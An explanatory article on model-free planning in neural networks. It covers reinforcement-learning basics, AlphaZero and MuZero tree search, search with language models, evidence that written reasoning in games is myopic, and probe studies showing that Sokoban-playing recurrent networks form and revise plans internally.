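# Model-free planning in neural networks, and whether large language models plan internally

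## Policies, values and models: the basic terms

Model-free planning is planning-like behaviour in a neural network that has no built-in search procedure and no separate model of its environment. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn by trial and error to act towards a goal. Most programs that plan follow a procedure written by their programmers. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, works through possible continuations of a game before it moves. A trained network may lack any such procedure and still act as though it had looked ahead. During training, it may have learned good estimates of which actions tend to turn out well, or it may have learned a planning procedure of its own.

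The same uncertainty applies to large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text one small piece at a time, and their design includes no separate component for deciding where a sentence or an argument will end. Whether they plan anyway is partly a question of fact and partly one of what "planning" means. The vocabulary of reinforcement learning helps to separate these two questions.

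### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a loop between an agent, which acts, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment answers with a new state and a reward, a single number that marks how good or bad the immediate result is. In chess the state is the position, the actions are the legal moves, and the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The agent's aim is the total reward over the long run. Later rewards usually count for less, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1:

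G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

An agent always has a policy, and it may also have a value function and an environment model. The policy gives the probability of each possible action in a state. The value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given state, V(s), or after a given action in that state, Q(s, a). Value differs from reward. In chess, a move that gives up the queen looks terrible at first but has a high value if it forces checkmate. The environment model predicts which state and reward will follow an action. A programmer can supply the model, as with the rules of chess, or the agent can learn it from experience.

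Model-based methods use an environment model to work out what to do. Model-free methods do without one and adjust the policy or the values directly from what happened. The classic example is temporal-difference learning. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it compares the value it had stored for s with the reward it received plus the discounted value of s′, and shifts the stored value towards the new figure. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the standard rule, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

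V(s) ← V(s) + α[R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the stored value. The procedure corrects one estimate using another, and it never needs to predict what an untried action would have done.

### A fork with two rewards

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path runs through two points, A and B, and reaches a reward of 10 after three steps. The right path reaches a reward of 4 after one step. With a discount of 0.9 per step, going left is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 and going right is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

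One agent, the searcher, has a map. At the fork it traces each path on the map, works out the value of each turn and goes left. A second agent has no map but has walked the paths many times. Temporal-difference learning has carried the value of the reward backwards step by step, so this agent now stores 9 for B, 8.1 for A and 7.29 for the left turn at the fork. It compares 7.29 with 3.6 for the other turn and also goes left, so an observer who sees only the turns cannot tell the two agents apart. The second agent is making a value-guided choice, which means it takes the action with the highest learned value without simulating what would follow.

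Now let a wall close the left path just beyond B. Someone sets each agent down at B, lets it run into the wall, and carries it back to the fork. The searcher's map no longer contains a route to the 10, so the left path is worth nothing and the searcher turns right at once. The other agent has corrected exactly one number, the value of B. Its figure for the left turn is still 7.29, and left it goes. Even with α set to 1, so that every new estimate replaces the old one outright, the correction travels back only one step per walk:

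| Stage | Value of B | Value of A | Value of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| After meeting the wall | 0 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| After one walk from the fork | 0 | 0 | 7.29 |
| After two walks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent does not turn right until the third walk. With a learning rate of one half, it wastes five walks before the left turn's value falls below 3.6. A faster learner would waste fewer, but Russek and colleagues stress that model-based and model-free agents differ in kind. An agent with a model can choose correctly without retraining once it has learned about the change locally, whereas a purely model-free agent must generally first travel from the choice point to the place that changed. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes the same weakness in model-free methods, which usually reach a good policy but need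 a great deal of experience to do so and must relearn when the environment changes.

### Habits and goal-directed action

Russek and colleagues trace the logic of the changed-environment test to Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes, and sort its versions by what the experimenter changes. In a detour task, the connections change, as with the wall beyond B. In a revaluation task, only a reward changes. If the reward on the left drops from 10 to 4, the left path is worth 2.92, less than the 3.6 on the right, so a searcher given the new reward should switch to the right path.

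Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, linked psychologists' distinction between habits and goal-directed action to reinforcement learning, with habits relying on stored values and goal-directed action on search. In the experiments they discuss, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food tray for a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellet less desirable, either by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by pairing it with illness. When they return the lever, they deliver no pellets, so the rats cannot learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that foresees the pellet should press less, but one that relies on a stored value should keep pressing, because that value records only how good pressing has been.

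Rats use both methods. After moderate training, making the food pellet unappealing reduces how much they press the lever for it. After long training on one lever and one food, it makes little difference, but rats trained for a long time on two actions and two foods stayed sensitive to the change. Daw and colleagues explain this pattern by the kinds of error each method makes. Search takes time and memory, and its errors accumulate with each step, while stored values take little computation to look up but are slow to reflect new experience. They propose that the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Whether or not that explanation is right, the results are a reason for caution in studying neural networks, because the same visible skill can depend on foresight at one stage of training and on habit at a later one.

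An agent can also pass one version of the test and fail the other. Suppose it stores a successor representation, which records, for each choice, how often it can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits discounted. At the fork, such an agent holds 0.729 discounted visits to the left reward and 0.9 to the right one. It multiplies these by the current rewards, so when the left reward drops to 4, it gets 2.92 for left and 3.6 for right and switches at once, with no search. If the wall goes up instead, it still holds 0.729 for the left reward, which it can no longer reach. Russek and colleagues use simulations to map which changes such agents can and cannot adapt to. Adapting to a changed reward therefore does not show that a system simulates anything, and a blocked path is the harder test.

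### Planning at the moment of choice and planning beforehand

In decision-time planning, an agent uses an environment model's predictions about the future to choose its next action. In background planning, it uses the model during training to improve its policy or values, and may then act without further simulation. The post *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* gives Dyna as the classic example of background planning.

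Dyna is a family of designs for agents that learn by trial and error while building a model of the world. Sutton (1990) presented it, with results from a navigation task, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. A Dyna agent alternates between real steps and steps imagined with the model, and learns from both. Sutton used the term "execution-time planning" because the imagined steps run while the agent is operating. However, these steps work by changing stored values, which the agent consults when it acts.

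After meeting the wall, a Dyna agent can replay remembered steps before its next walk. With α at 1, it replays the step from A to B and sets the value of A to 0, then replays the step from the fork to A and sets the value of the left turn to 0. It then turns right on its first real attempt, although at the fork it only compares two values. So an agent can pass the changed-environment test without planning at the moment of choice, if it has had time to rehearse. A language model in use has little opportunity to rehearse this way, because its learned weights ordinarily stay fixed while it writes.

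Planning is harder to detect in neural networks. The agents at the fork had to discover the wall, but a network's input often shows the whole situation, including the wall. For such a network, a blocked path is a different state. If training covered enough blocked paths, a good value function can assign this state a low value directly, much as a strong chess player can recognise a bad position at a glance. Behaviour alone will therefore seldom show whether a network is planning, so researchers have to examine its internal computation.

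### A language model as a policy

A language model fits this scheme fairly well. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model is the policy, because it takes the text and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The immediate effect of an action is trivial to predict, since the new state is the old text plus one token. It is harder to predict how the text will continue, what a user will reply, and whether the answer will be right. This description doesn't require a reward. In the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns only to predict the next token of existing text, and that is enough to make it a policy.

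The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer performs the same type of calculation with its own learned settings, called weights. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one next-token prediction.

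The residual stream is the running list of numbers at each token's position. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to the numbers, so later layers can still use what an early layer contributed. Layers can also bring in information from earlier positions. If a model has computed something about a word it will produce ten tokens later, that information has to be in the residual stream at some position and layer.

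A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents a recognisable concept, such as "this text is in French". Often the pattern is a direction, and the activations extend further along it when the concept applies.

Researchers look for such information with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a network's activations. The common linear kind multiplies the activations g by learned weights wₖ and adds up the products to get a score wₖ · g for each possible answer k. High accuracy doesn't prove that the network has extracted the information, because the probe may have learned to work out the answer from scratch. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, therefore compares probes on the activations with matching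 probes on the raw puzzle board. If the probes on the activations do much better, the network itself has extracted the information, though that information may have no effect on its output.

An intervention tests whether a representation affects the network's behaviour. The experimenter removes, adds or swaps activations during a run and observes what the network then does. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* describes one method, which adds the probe's weights for an answer k to the activations, so that g becomes g + wₖ. This pushes the network towards representing k. If its behaviour shifts as k would predict, the representation has a causal role. The result does not show how the network arrived at the representation, or whether it considered any others. A large enough push can also disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the concept, so comparisons with other pushes of similar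 size matter.

### What would count as planning

In "model-free planning", "model-free" describes how a network was trained, and "planning" describes what it computes when it acts. A model-free network learned without an explicit environment model, which *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* takes to mean anything that designers introduce to approximate how the environment behaves. This includes a simulator, and also a network whose wiring imitates a search over a simulator. The absence of such a model doesn't show what procedure the trained network carries out, because training can produce procedures that nobody specified. Conversely, a Dyna agent learns with a model but may then act on stored values alone.

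Whether language models are trained model-free is comparatively easy to answer, because their standard training gives them no environment model to search with. What they compute is still an open question. Latent planning means planning in their activations without writing the plan down.

Bush and colleagues define planning without requiring an explicit model, a requirement that no ordinary language model could meet. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences (by any method), and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition applies to both search programs and trained networks. One can check a search program by reading its code and logging each simulated path, but the evidence for a trained network has to come from experiments. Researchers can use probes to look for future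 actions and their effects in the activations. One sign of evaluation would be the network abandoning a bad plan for a better one before it acts. Researchers can then alter the plan and test whether the behaviour changes.

By this standard, the searcher at the fork plans, but the agent with stored values does not, because it considers no specific route that it could inspect or reject. Its value of 7.29 is in a sense a prediction of consequences, but it summarises how things tend to go after a left turn and doesn't correspond to any particular sequence of steps.

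Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions to establish. A language model that settled on a later word and wrote towards it would have formed something like a plan and acted on it, but it might not have compared that word with any alternatives.

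## Explicit search in AlphaZero and in written reasoning

AlphaZero compares alternatives with a search that its programmers wrote into the code. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented the program as a single method for chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero starts with only the rules of the game and learns by playing against itself. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine, although it searched about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

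AlphaZero needs to search relatively few positions because a neural network steers the search towards promising moves. For any position s, the network returns a probability for every move and a value v, which estimates the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. This network supplies both the policy and the value function, and the rules of the game serve as the environment model.

### How the tree grows

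AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the current position, and each simulation normally adds one new position. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move. For each move a from a position s, the program stores a visit count N(s, a), the average value Q(s, a) of the simulations that went through that move, and a prior P(s, a), which is the probability the network gave the move before any search.

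A simulation begins at the root with selection. The program follows the move with the highest score, does the same in the position that results, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the score in its simplest form:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum Σ N(s, b) counts the visits to all moves b from s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. This bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while it tries others, so the search eventually returns even to a move with a poor average. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule with values from the opponent's side.

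Next, in the expansion and evaluation steps, the program adds the new position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The move probabilities become the priors for the next moves, and v becomes the estimate of the position's value. Earlier Monte Carlo programs estimated this value by playing random moves to the end of the game. AlphaZero uses v instead, unless the game is already over, in which case it uses the result under the rules.

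The program then backs the value up along the path it took. For every move on the path, it works out a new average and adds one to the visit count:

Q ← (N · Q + v) / (N + 1), then N ← N + 1

Traditional chess engines use minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best reply and passes only that reply's value up the tree. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax carries the largest of a network's errors to the root, whereas errors tend to cancel when values are averaged, as they are in AlphaZero.

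After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the root move with the most visits. A high average from a single visit might be a fluke, but a move collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well.

### A search that changes the move

Suppose White can take a pawn with the queen or make a quiet move. The network gives the capture a prior of 0.7 and the quiet move 0.3. It values the position after the capture at +0.4 for White, who is a pawn up. However, Black has a reply that traps the queen, and the network values every position after that reply at −0.8. It also gives that reply the highest prior among Black's moves. Along the quiet line, it values every position at +0.25. Let c be 1, count the Q of an untried move as 0, and settle ties in favour of the higher prior. Eight simulations then run as follows:

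| Simulation | Score of capture | Score of quiet move | Move followed | Value backed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Capture | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | Capture | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | Quiet | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.51 | Quiet | +0.25 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.45 | Quiet | +0.25 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.42 | Quiet | +0.25 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Quiet | +0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.38 | Capture | −0.8 |

The second simulation goes one move past the capture and finds the reply that traps the queen. The capture's average falls to (0.4 − 0.8)/2 = −0.2. At the third simulation its score is −0.2 + 0.7 × √2/3 = 0.13, while the quiet move scores 0.3 × √2 = 0.42. The next five simulations therefore go to the quiet move. By the eighth, the capture's bonus has grown enough that the search tries it again, and the result is again bad. The quiet move ends with five visits and the capture with three, so AlphaZero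 plays the quiet move.

Every value in the table came from the same network with the same weights. Its estimate was wrong for the position before Black's reply but correct for the position after it. Search helps in cases like this, where the network's estimates are more accurate a few moves further on.

### Training the network on its own searches

The eight visits also provide a lesson for the network. As shares, they come to 0.375 for the capture and 0.625 for the quiet move. These shares, written π, become the target for the network's move probabilities p, and the final result of the game, z, becomes the target for its value. Silver and colleagues train the network to reduce a loss, a measure of its total error:

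l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large, and its c is a different constant from the one in the search. The middle term is smallest when p equals π. It is 0.89 with the original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and would be 0.66 if the network matched the search exactly. Training moves the weights slightly toward that match, so the quiet move starts with a higher prior the next time a similar position comes up.

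*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the search as a policy improvement operator, which turns the network's move probabilities into stronger ones. Training moves the network's output towards these stronger probabilities, which improves the next search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes a similar method, in which a network (the "apprentice") learns to imitate a tree search (the "expert"). In both methods, search chooses the current move and also serves as background planning, because its results train a policy that can later run without it.

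Researchers can switch off the search to measure how much the network has learned. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) does this to AlphaZero in two ways. With the policy alone, the program plays the move the network rates most probable. When it uses only the value, it evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best one, which still requires the rules of the game and one move of look-ahead.

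AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played Go about 2,000 Elo points better with search than with the same network's policy alone, according to *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019). Elo is the rating scale used in chess, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. With a 2,000-point gap, the weaker side would almost never win a game.

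The network can still play very well without search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates a network from KataGo, an open-source Go program, at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. Searching with eight simulations a move adds roughly 325 points, and 512 simulations add about 1,762, which puts the program more than 600 points above the best human. The ratings with search are extrapolations, because they add gaps measured between versions of KataGo to a rating on the human scale. In chess, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that was trained on tree search, as AlphaZero was. Its policy plays at grandmaster level without search. That could be very good pattern recognition, or the network may have learned to look ahead internally.

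### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's simulations need an exact copy of the rules. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaces that copy with a learned model. One learned function turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. The tree search runs much as it does in AlphaZero, but each step along a branch leads from one hidden state to the next, and the program checks the legality of moves only at the root.

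To train the model, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the actions through the model for five steps. It then adjusts all three functions together to bring the predicted rewards closer to the observed rewards, the predicted values closer to the later results, and the predicted policies closer to the search's visit counts. The hidden state only has to carry information that helps predict these quantities, so it need not encode the board. A model can therefore be good enough to plan with even if it contains no recognisable copy of its world, and a probe that looks for such a copy could miss the model.

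MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also beat the strongest earlier Atari program, which was model-free, on 42 of 57 games. Schrittwieser and colleagues also replaced MuZero's search-based training with a model-free objective on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The network then learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score, so search was valuable for training.

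After training, the Atari agents depended much less on search. Extra simulations improved their scores only slightly and stopped helping beyond about 100, and the agents played well from the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search. They also suspect that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go, where longer searches kept improving play even at about a hundred times the search time used in training.

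MuZero learns its model, but its programmers still supplied the search algorithm and a separate component for the model. It therefore searches explicitly and is not an example of model-free planning.

### Adding search to a language model

A language model can take the network's place in a tree search, where the positions are unfinished texts and an outside program decides which of them to extend. The model can also write out the branches itself and refer back to them as it continues. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built both in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* and called them external and internal search. "Internal" here means within the text the model generates, not within its activations, where latent planning would take place.

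Their main model, MAV, has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini models, but it trained only on board games written as text and cannot hold a conversation. Given a position, it lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then names the best. It learned these estimates from game engines (Stockfish for chess). Given a position and a move, it writes out the new position. MAV thus acts as policy, value function and environment model at once. Even on randomly generated chess boards that would never arise in a normal game, it updated the position correctly 99.6% of the time.

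For external search, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls MAV at each new position, with no chess engine to supply the rules. Playing strength rises steadily with the number of simulations:

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

These ratings are based on a fit to Stockfish's published ratings, which come from fast games that the search versions of MAV would be too slow to play, so the trend is more reliable than the absolute figures. The 286-point gain is far smaller than AlphaGo Zero's 2,000, though chess and Go are different games and MAV was already very strong without search.

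For internal search, Schultz and colleagues turned search trees into text and trained MAV further on them. The model learned to write out its best moves and the replies to them, attach values, pass the values back up by minimax and name a final move, in one continuous output. The prompt sets the depth and breadth of the tree. Strength again increased with the size of the search, and the model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of nearly 6,000 test positions. In one example, it initially ranked a move to d6 highest. After writing out its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. This is the same kind of reversal as in the queen example, but here the model's output includes every step of the search.

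Both versions depend on accurate value estimates, which are easy to get for chess because engines can label millions of positions. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to design a value function for general conversation. The environment model can also be a weak point. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* has a language model translate a game's rules into Python code. A conventional planner then uses that code for its simulations, so the language model doesn't have to keep track of the game.

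### When more search makes answers worse

Outside board games, a bigger search budget doesn't always help. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) applied AlphaZero-style search to Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023. Each action was a whole sentence of reasoning, and a copy of the model with an extra output estimated whether the text so far would lead to a correct answer. They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Game24, in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24.

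| Method and task | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style search, GSM8K | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| Modified search, GSM8K | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| AlphaZero-style search, Game24 | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Modified search, Game24 | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the standard search with the large budget used more than 16,000 tokens per problem and scored only slightly higher than a method that used about 3,500. That method wrote 32 complete answers, picked the one with the highest estimated value, and scored 53.4%. The decline on Game24 is smaller, at 1.4 percentage points, while scores at the medium and large budgets vary by about one point between settings.

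Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees behind wrong answers and found that the search had concentrated its visits on a few options favoured early on. The final choice also follows the visit counts, so better options with few visits were unlikely to be chosen. Their modified version divides the simulation budget into rounds. It might give eight candidate sentences one simulation each, drop the worse half, give the remaining four two simulations each, and continue until one is left. It also changes how random noise enters the choice of candidates. Removing the rounds lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. Since the language model and its value estimates stayed the same, the decline came from how the search allocated its simulations. The experiment covers one small model, so the budget at which gains stop may be quite different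 for stronger ones.

### Whether written reasoning works as search

Reasoning models are language models trained to write at length before answering. On a strategic problem, the text often looks like a search, listing a move, a likely reply, and then an alternative move. MAV learned to write search trees because its training data included such trees, with the values already passed back correctly. General reasoning models have not been trained systematically in this way, and their answers may not depend on the branches they write.

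Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with four-in-a-row, played on a 4-by-9 board where a player may place a piece on any empty square. Chess would have been a poorer choice because models may have memorised much of it. They held a tournament among 27 models and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read, which excluded proprietary systems such as GPT-5 that return only summaries. They then used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 pieces of written reasoning into trees of the moves and replies mentioned in each, and checked the results against trees made by people.

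Models that wrote larger trees won more often, but the advantage came from breadth, the number of first moves they considered. Once the researchers controlled for breadth, depth had no detectable effect on winning. The models' maximum depth averaged 1.78 moves, counting each side's moves separately, compared with an earlier estimate of four to six for people. This comparison is rough because the human estimate came from fitting a model to people's choices, not from anything they wrote.

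To find out how the trees related to the moves played, Chen and colleagues compared several formulas for predicting a model's choice. All of them score a board by counting simple patterns, such as three in a row with room for a fourth. The full-tree formula scores the ends of the branches and passes those scores back by minimax. The myopic formula scores only the board right after each first move and ignores the rest of the tree. A third formula mixes the two:

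V = (1 − γ) · (score of this board) + γ · (best value among the branches below)

"Best" here means best for the side to move. The formula is fully myopic at γ = 0 and uses the whole tree at γ = 1.

In the queen example, the board right after the capture scores +0.4, and the line in which Black traps the queen scores −0.8. The value of the capture is therefore 0.4 − 1.2γ. This is below the quiet move's 0.25 for any γ above 0.125, so even a modest weight on the deeper line is enough to reject the capture. A myopic player would take the pawn even after writing out the line that loses the queen.

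The myopic formula predicted moves better than the full-tree formula for every language model tested. On turns where only one formula was right, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times. When the researchers fitted γ to the data, it was close to zero for every model. In the earlier work on people, the full-tree approach had predicted moves better.

Chen and colleagues then intervened on the text itself. For three models, they deleted parts of the written reasoning, had the model continue from what was left, and recorded how often it changed its move:

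| Text removed | Moves changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Final statement of the decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final statement and everything on the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Final statement and only the deeper lines on the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

Removing the largest branch about a rejected move, along with the final statement, changed the choice in at most 1.2% of cases. So the written reasoning affected the move, but nearly all the effect came from passages about a candidate move and its immediate consequences. Restoring the deeper lines lowered the rate of changed moves by at most 2.1 percentage points.

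In this game, then, the written reasoning compares candidate moves but does hardly any deep search. This is close to choosing moves by their estimated value, with the candidates written out. A short-sighted score can still reflect some of the future, because a row of three is valuable only for what may come next. The models that won most gave more weight to the opponent's threats when choosing moves.

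Ignoring the deeper lines may even be sensible. Chen and colleagues point out that acting on unreliable predictions of later positions could do more harm than good. They also suggest the network may be poor at passing values back through a tree scattered across a long text. MAV's success with written minimax shows that a transformer can learn to do this, at least for small trees and when trained specifically for it.

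The deletions also do not rule out that deeper lines matter. A model writes its reasoning in order, so a line it explored early can influence what it later writes about the first move, and that later text remains when the researchers delete the line. A model may also work out an opponent's reply in its activations without writing it down, and deleting text would not remove that computation.

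## Networks that learned to plan without a built-in search

Hidden computation is easier to study in a small network that plays a single game. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled grid. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. One push can make a level unsolvable long before the problem is obvious, and taking the nearest box to the nearest target may block the next one.

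The levels in these experiments are usually 10 by 10 squares, including an outer wall, and contain four boxes and four targets. A program generates them at random, so researchers can train a network on one set of levels and test it on others.

### Planning judged by behaviour

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan by trial and error alone. Earlier designs had built the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a tree of possible moves, into the network, but theirs has no such structure. Its memory has the shape of the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Each layer updates a square by combining its numbers with those of the neighbouring squares, using small tables of weights, called kernels, that are the same everywhere on the board.

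The network, called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), runs its three layers three times before each move, in rounds called ticks, and carries its memory over to the next move. It therefore applies nine layers in sequence for each move and can build on earlier computation.

The training is model-free. The network outputs move probabilities π and an estimate v of the total reward to come. Finishing a level earns 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, pushing it off again costs 1, and every step costs 0.01. After a stretch of play, the training program changes the policy's weights in the direction

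(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

Here g is the total reward that followed move a, with a value estimate in place of rewards far in the future, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the weights that makes a more probable. If v was 8 and g came to 11, the difference of +3 makes the move more likely next time. A negative difference would make it less likely. This rule does not train the network to predict the next board.

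Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They reasoned that a planner should handle unfamiliar situations, because it can work out an answer it has never seen. It should also learn from fairly little data and perform better when it has more time to compute.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of the test levels. A large ResNet, a network with ordinary stacked layers, solved 96%, and I2A, a design with built-in forward simulation, solved 84%. On levels with seven boxes, the DRC's success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with a published loss of 34% for I2A. When trained on just 10,000 levels, the DRC solved 6.5% fewer test levels than training levels. The gap was 33.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one tick.

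To test whether extra computation helped, Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The DRC then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

Programmed search still solved more of the hardest levels when it had enough time. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a larger DRC alone solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

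One would expect all of these results from a planner, but a large set of good rules of thumb might also generalise well. A recurrent network could benefit from extra steps just because it needs time to process the board. Deciding between these explanations required examining the activations.

### Reading the plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC and guessed that it would plan square by square. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The right answer depends on what the network does later in the level, so an accurate probe predicts its future behaviour.

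The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers at the square they make a prediction about, and have 160 weights, far too few to solve puzzles by themselves. They did much better than equivalent probes given the raw board. Letting them also read the neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at the square it applies to. When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets.

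The arrows change as the network computes. Bush and colleagues held the player still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation, and the probes' predictions improved over those ticks. In individual levels, several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they join. Programmers call this bidirectional search, and it saves time because each half covers only part of the distance.

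In other examples, the arrows first mark a short route that turns out to be blocked, then shift to a longer one. In others, they redirect a box to a different target. These cases suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are weaker evidence than the probe results because they were selected as illustrations.

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route, either for the player or for a box. They reflected and rotated these levels to get 200 of each type. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on that route, and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar size.

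| Layer changed | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for random patterns varied widely from pattern to pattern, but on average they were well below those for the probes' patterns. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also shifted to form a plan for the long route.

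The network's plans and its benefit from extra thinking time appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps, up to 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could decode more accurately also gained more from five extra thinking steps.

Du and Chung (2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*) later gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question, but withheld the published findings and web access. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of the original study's 11 main findings. They did best on the probing results and did not discover that the network searches from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered less than 20% of the findings, so the agents' success is unlikely to come from the underlying models remembering the published paper. The check is not fully independent,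 because Chung also co-wrote the original study.

### Pacing to gain computing time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) probed another DRC on a standard set of hard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted moves about 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

The researchers also changed the planned direction of a box in 24,000 test cases, and the box moved in the new direction 49.3% of the time. Some of the changes would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave, and the network tended not to follow those. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate was 82.5%. The player's planned direction mattered less than the boxes' in these levels, and changing it succeeded only 7.1% and 20.7% of the time on the same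 two measures.

Giving the network six thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the network without that time had put its first box on a target about four steps too early. Thinking time therefore seems to help by keeping the network from pushing boxes before its plan is ready.

The network can also gain time to plan by moving. Sometimes the player walks in a loop without touching a box and ends up where it started, although every step reduces the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five steps. On the hard levels, they found that plans were less accurate at the start of a cycle than at the same point in other levels. The plans then grew faster, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37 outside cycles.

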